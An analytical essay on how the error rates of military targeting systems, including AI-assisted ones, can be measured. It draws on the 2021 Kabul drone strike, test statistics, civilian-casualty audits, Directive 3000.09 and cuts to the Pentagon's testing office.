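On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Americans had followed his car for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing to bomb the airport, where they were evacuating people from Afghanistan. Common Dreams reports that the Americans mistook the water containers he was carrying for explosives.

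General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. In the 36 hours before the strike, the Americans received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them contradictory. Several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

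As many as six drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived at 8.52 a.m. The drones followed it across the city. The men in the car collected a bag, unloaded jugs at another compound, and later loaded items that the team "assessed at the time to be explosives". At 4.53 p.m., when the car was parked about three kilometres from the airport, the team fired a missile at it.

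McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed and that the team had cross-checked what they saw against all the available intelligence. But Corollas are common in Kabul, and the intelligence had already made the team suspicious of a white one, so finding a match was weak confirmation. Each later observation came from watching the same car with the same suspicion. Aid workers load containers too, so the jugs were poor evidence of a bomb. One compound the car visited housed the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. Finding out who worked there would have been a more independent check than watching more hours of video.

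The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports his conclusion that the mistaken assessment came mainly from "interpretation of intelligence and observed movement of the vehicle". He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of law. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the review also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

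Some later commentary connects the strike with AI. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests a "very real possibility" that software matched the car's movements to a pattern for car bombs and nominated it as a target, though it accepts that outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. It also calls confirmation bias a common problem with AI, but Said's remarks about confirmation bias were about the people who carried out the strike.

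The public record attributes the error to people. The official summary does not mention AI, and McKenzie said the team chose the car because of its movements at a place they were already watching. The New York Times' account of 66 partly redacted pages from CENTCOM's own investigation, quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, also describes wrong conclusions by "military analysts". Said's full report is classified, as is a further evaluation listed on the page for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). Either could mention software, but no published evidence supports listing the strike as an AI error.

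People would therefore still make this kind of mistake without AI. The Kabul team had about eight hours, compared with the 20 seconds that one officer spent on each name in Gaza, and still misjudged an aid worker. More time might have helped, since Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Said thought even eight hours made careful analysis difficult. But Said's recommendations were mostly about how the team should use its time. They included procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during an operation, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

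## How lethal error rates can be measured

The investigation of the Kabul strike explained one mistake but could not show how often such mistakes happen. To estimate a rate, an army can test a system before using it, monitor it in use, and audit strikes afterwards. But tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, monitoring rarely reveals the truth about people the software did not flag, and audits depend on how investigators classify the dead.

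### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers show a classifier $n$ harmless vehicles and it never labels one as a threat. Its error rate may still be above zero, because a classifier that rarely errs will often pass a short test by luck. If its error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

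$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\dfrac{3}{n}$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If testers allow for one error in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so they need about 4,700 trials.

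Even a classifier that meets the standard will often fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of what the standard allows, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,000.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. In the earlier example, an army screens a million people, 1,000 of them fighters, with a classifier that catches 90% of the fighters. The false positive rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 for nine in ten of the flagged people to be fighters. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 trials on harmless people with no false positives.

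### Three thousand pictures from thirty videos

The formula assumes that the result of one trial carries no information about the next. Thirty videos of 100 frames each contain 3,000 pictures, but software that recognises a bus in one frame will probably recognise it in the next frame too. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$n_{\text{eff}}=\dfrac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$

where $m$ is the number of frames per video and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same video. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are worth about 59 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 5% instead of 0.1%.

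If a test produces no errors, testers have none to compare and cannot estimate $\rho$. The cautious choice is to count each video as one trial, which gives a limit of 9.5%.

Extra copies of a system don't help measure its error rate. If the Patriot batteries in Iraq all used the same criteria for anti-radiation missiles, running one aircraft's flight path through 60 of them would have tested the criteria only once.

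### Terrain and population

A clean test also limits the error rate only for the mixture of cases in the test. If a share $w_k$ of the cases on the battlefield come from condition $k$, where the error rate is $p_k$, the overall rate is

$p_{\text{field}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$

A detector that errs on 0.1% of desert pictures and 5% of jungle pictures would have an error rate of 0.59% in a test where 90% of the pictures show desert and the rest show jungle. The same software would have an error rate of 4.51% in a campaign where those proportions were reversed.

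Testers therefore need separate results for each condition. With four kinds of terrain and two seasons, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of the eight combinations takes about 24,000 error-free trials. If a combination hasn't been tested, its error rate could be as high as 100%. This was roughly the case for Project Maven's models in snow before 2022.

Harmless people who resemble fighters are the most likely to be false positives, but a random sample contains few of them. If one phone in 10,000 belonged to a journalist, a test on 100,000 random phones, like SKYNET's, would include about ten journalists. Even if the software cleared all ten, its false positive rate for journalists could be as high as 26%.

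Testers can deal with this by seeking out such people and reporting the results for them separately. Aid workers are an obvious group to include. Just Security points out that they often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and keep in regular contact with armed groups. Their movements and phone records can therefore look military. Testers can also establish ground truth more easily for aid workers than for most people, because their employers know who they are.

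### Red teams

A red team is a group of specialists who try to make a system fail. They can find weaknesses that a random sample would miss, as the Marines did with their somersaults and cardboard box. But their success rate is not the system's average error rate. All eight Marines evaded the detector because each had picked a trick he expected to work.

A red team's failure to fool the system is no better a measure of the average error rate than the team's success would be. Even if the team fails 3,000 times, the $3/n$ limit does not apply to a real enemy, because its attempts are not a random sample of what that enemy will try.

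Red-teaming is useful because it produces a list of failures. Engineers can try to correct each one, and testers can then measure how often the same circumstances arise in ordinary use. It also helps to record how much effort it took to cause each failure, because a system that volunteers can fool in an afternoon is less robust than one that resists paid experts for months.

### Protected emblems

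The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors, and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article proposes pass-or-fail tests that an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that it had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their region.

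A good version of this test would use pairs of pictures of the same vehicle, one with the emblem and one without. If the recommendation doesn't change, the software is probably ignoring the emblem. Testers would need pictures taken from above, at night and through dust, since a cross painted on a roof may be invisible to a thermal camera.

If a system never proposed marked vehicles as targets, fighters might paint crosses on their own. The law forbids that, and the software could send such cases to a person. A bigger limitation is that most civilians carry no emblem. The test would not have helped the school in Minab or people whom software picks out from their phone records.

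### Detecting drift

Once a system is in use, its operators can look for distribution shift by comparing its inputs with the data from the tests, which engineers call drift detection. One simple measure, which banks use to check their credit scores, is the population stability index. It sorts the values of a feature into groups and compares the share of cases in each group, $e_i$ in the test data and $a_i$ in recent data:

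$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\dfrac{a_i}{e_i}$

Banks conventionally treat a value above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose 5% of the people in the test data had recently changed address, and that after an evacuation order the share rises to 50%. The index is then

$0.45\ln 10-0.45\ln\dfrac{0.50}{0.95}\approx1.3$

If a million people were displaced, an automatic check could suspend the scores until someone had tested them on the displaced population. The displacement would be obvious without statistics, but a busy officer might not remember that address changes were one of the features.

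Drift detection can miss changes that matter. The chance of seeing features $x$ together with the correct label $y$ is

$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$

and comparing inputs can reveal only a change in $P(x)$. If militants start lending their phones to their brothers, the phones' records may look much the same as before, while the person carrying the phone is more often a civilian. That is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, and operators can detect it only by finding out who the people are. The opposite also happens. A new phone tariff might change everyone's calling habits and set off the alarm without making the scores any less accurate.

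Small changes in how often a classifier flags cases take many cases to detect. If it normally flags 1% of cases, operators need about 3,600 cases before a rise to 1.5% exceeds three standard errors. Software that scores phones can process that many in moments, but US forces struck fewer than a third as many targets on the first day in Iran.

### The people whom nobody checks

An army may learn whether its software was right about the people it flags, because it investigates them, but it seldom investigates anyone else. In the example of a million people, 989,110 are not flagged, and 100 of those are fighters. To find ten of them through random checks, the army would have to investigate about 99,000 people. It will usually learn of a false negative only when someone attacks, and it will not know how many more fighters the software missed.

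Investigators can save effort by checking more of the people just below the threshold, where most of the missed fighters should be, and fewer of the rest. They then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. They still have to check some people with the lowest scores, because a fighter whose habits resemble nobody else's may score very low.

The false positive rate is much easier to estimate, because when fighters are rare, almost everyone is harmless. In the example, dividing the 9,990 wrong flags by the whole population gives 0.999%, close to the true rate of 1%. An army can therefore estimate how often it flags civilians by carefully checking a random sample of the flagged names. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did this once, early in the war in Gaza, and found that 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong. An army would have to repeat the check whenever the threshold or the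 population changed.

Another approach is to run new software for a few months while people choose targets without seeing its output, so its labels cause no deaths. Analysts can then compare the labels with what the army later learns.

### When the dead count as combatants

After a strike, investigators can visit the site, identify the dead and ask who they were. Often they do none of this, and the measured error rate then depends on what they assume about the unidentified dead.

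In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved their innocence after their deaths. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government counted all men of military age near a target as combatants. Whether or not the government followed this practice, its effect on an error rate is easy to calculate.

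Suppose strikes kill 100 people, 40 of them civilians, and evidence of civilian status emerges for four of the 40. An army that counts everyone else as a combatant will record only those four civilian deaths, so its targeting will appear 96% accurate when it is 60% accurate. If the army searched less thoroughly for evidence, its targeting would appear even more accurate.

Counting every unidentified person as a civilian would produce the opposite error. Investigators can avoid both errors by giving a range. If they have good evidence that 20 of 100 dead were fighters and four were civilians, but know nothing about the other 76, the civilian share is between 4% and 80%. A range that wide means they need more evidence.

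The default matters more if developers use past strikes to train the next version of the software. Civilians killed by mistake then enter the training data as confirmed fighters, and the software learns to classify similar people as fighters.

### One strike in 157, or one in five

The American-led coalition's air war against Islamic State in Iraq shows how far an official rate can differ from one measured on the ground. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the coalition's data showed that 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated strikes on the ground for The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one in five had killed civilians.

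Investigators looked at 103 strikes in three areas that Islamic State had controlled. They also gave coalition analysts the coordinates and date range of every strike and examined the responses, according to an extract in *Those who don't count and those who can't count*, from Geographical Imaginations. They found a lethal error rate more than 31 times the official one.

Chance cannot explain the difference. At the official rate, 103 strikes would include fewer than one that killed civilians, but the survey found about 21. If the strikes were independent, the 95% interval for the survey's rate would run from 13% to 29%. The true uncertainty is larger, because strikes in the same area have a lot in common.

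The three areas may not represent the whole of Iraq. Strikes on fighters in open desert would probably kill fewer civilians, so the national rate could be well below one in five. But both figures could be right only if just 445 or so of the 14,000 strikes hit places like those in the survey and no other strike killed a civilian. It is much more likely that the coalition did not know about most of the deaths.

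After a 2015 strike in Mosul, the coalition released a video of buildings exploding, with a caption that called them a car-bomb factory. They were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. Four members of the family died, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), and officials eventually admitted the mistake. Until then, the strike was recorded as a success because the only evidence of what the missiles had hit was the label that had led to the attack.

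Neither rate measures wrongful targeting directly, because both include strikes that correctly hit fighters but also kill a passer-by. Khan and Gopal attributed some of the deaths to such strikes, and many others to poor or outdated intelligence.

### Strikes with no record of the software

Auditors can measure a classifier's errors only if someone recorded where the military used it. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. The US military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

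According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a CENTCOM spokesperson first told reporters who asked about AI that there was no indication it had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then undermined that answer by saying the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described.

Al-Rawi may have been a bystander to a correctly identified target, in which case his death was not a classification error. If it was one, the same gap in the records would prevent investigators from recognising it. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they examine whether civilians were harmed, not what technology selected the target. Without a record of the technology, nobody can compare the strikes that used the software with those that did not.

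### The human error rate

A software error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate to compare it with. CNA, a research institute that works for the US Navy, has done much of the American research on civilian harm in Afghanistan. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

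That is half of the incidents that harmed civilians, not half of all strikes. Calculating a rate per strike also requires the share of strikes that harm civilians. Nobody has shown that the Afghan proportion also held in Iraq. If it did, the coalition's figures would imply one misidentification that killed civilians in every 314 strikes, and the field survey's figures would imply one in every ten. So even for ordinary targeting by humans, the plausible rates differ by a factor of 31.

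Crootof also reports the same experts' finding that as special operations missions in Afghanistan harmed fewer civilians, a larger share of them succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that an army must choose between restraint and success. It does not prove that restraint leads to success, because better intelligence would improve both.

### Could machines do better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually distinguish civilians from fighters better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can wait for better evidence when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also feels no anger when a comrade dies, and can combine data from more sensors than a person can. Arkin expects machines to make fewer mistakes than people, whose record is poor, but he doesn't expect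 them to be perfect.

Some of the human errors in recent wars fit this argument. The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct data under stress, and the troops near Barisha had seconds to decide about a van driving towards American soldiers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise says that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", though it cites no measurements.

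Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and one of Arkin's main critics, replied that the law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and that recognising a civilian often depends on understanding what people intend. The first objection is weaker now because modern software learns from examples instead of a written definition. But the examples must be correct, and armies often have only lists of suspects. The second objection still applies wherever nobody can later check what someone intended.

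Arkin's case is also weaker when the comparison is with drone crews rather than infantry. A crew thousands of kilometres away is in no danger, so it can already wait before firing. The team in Kabul watched a car for eight hours and still misjudged it, though its members did fear for the people at the airport.

A lower error rate might not save lives if software also makes strikes more frequent. For example, if people choose the targets for 100 strikes and get 5% of them wrong, the army carries out five wrongful strikes. If software gets only 2% wrong but lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes, 20 of them are wrongful.

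Researchers could test Arkin's claim by giving soldiers, software, and soldiers using the software the same recorded cases, with the same evidence and the same time to decide. They would need to know the correct answer for each case, and some cases would need to involve unfamiliar places and people trying to deceive. They would also have to compare false positives at the same detection rate, because labelling fewer people as fighters can reduce false positives while missing more real fighters.

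A test needs fewer cases if soldiers and software judge the same ones, since only their disagreements help to show who is better. Suppose that in 1,000 cases involving civilians, both judge 965 correctly and both misjudge five. The software alone misjudges eight, and the soldiers alone misjudge 22. The software's error rate is then 1.3% and the soldiers' 2.7%. If they were equally good, the 30 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only 1.6% of the time. If each group judged different cases, researchers would need about 2,300 cases per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%.

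The published comparison of Maven with human analysts was a step in this direction, but it measured how well each identified objects, not whether they could recognise a civilian. Recorded cases also have a weakness, because the ones with known answers tend to be those somebody investigated, and these may be easier or harder to judge than the rest.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on testing such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

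Both must also go through realistic tests, including tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". After a weapon enters service, the armed service that owns it must monitor whether changes in the software or surroundings require more tests. On paper, the directive covers distribution shift and deliberate deception.

Three senior officials must generally review and approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A weapon that operators supervise while it defends a base or a ship against incoming missiles is exempt, and this exemption probably covers a Patriot battery. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

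The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce the probability of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without defining them, and leaves minimum reliability thresholds to later work. A single limit would suit few weapons, since a missile interceptor at sea and a drone over a city pose very different risks to civilians. But without a limit for each weapon, testers cannot calculate how many trials they need.

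Its definition of an unintended engagement is also narrow. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If software wrongly labels a man as a militant and a commander approves the strike, the commander did intend to attack that man, so the strike may not count. The deaths in Minab may not count either, because the planners probably meant to hit the building. A generous reading would include both cases because nobody intended to attack a civilian, but the text is ambiguous.

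It is unclear how far the directive applies to software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and that it should explicitly cover the software that selects targets and directs the weapons. The directive requires developers to test the AI in a weapon, but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says, it lacks specific testing protocols for AI. It can also be unclear how to classify a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy.

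### Cuts to the test office

The directive assigns much of the error measurement to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons on its list have met them, and decides what data the armed services must collect once a weapon is in use.

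On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) called some of the office's functions redundant, said they slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, while Congress's auditors counted 126 authorised civilian posts. The official's civilian figure probably leaves out vacant posts.

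The auditors' review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives more of the findings. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, but the number of authorised civilian posts fell much faster, so each post now covers nearly six programmes instead of about two.

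For roughly two months, staff also lost access to the central store of test data, which a contractor had managed. The auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The armed services still run their own tests, so a weapon may be tested without this office's oversight, but the people who judge the results are then less independent of the people who want to buy the weapon.

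Outsiders can also see less. By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the same letter. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected its testing.

### The rules in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The White House memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. No updated directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. The testing methods may stay partly secret, because the memorandum allows officials to classify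 them.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. With those records, investigators could find out whether software had selected a target, which CENTCOM could not do after al-Rawi's death. The draft would make the test office responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request this year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
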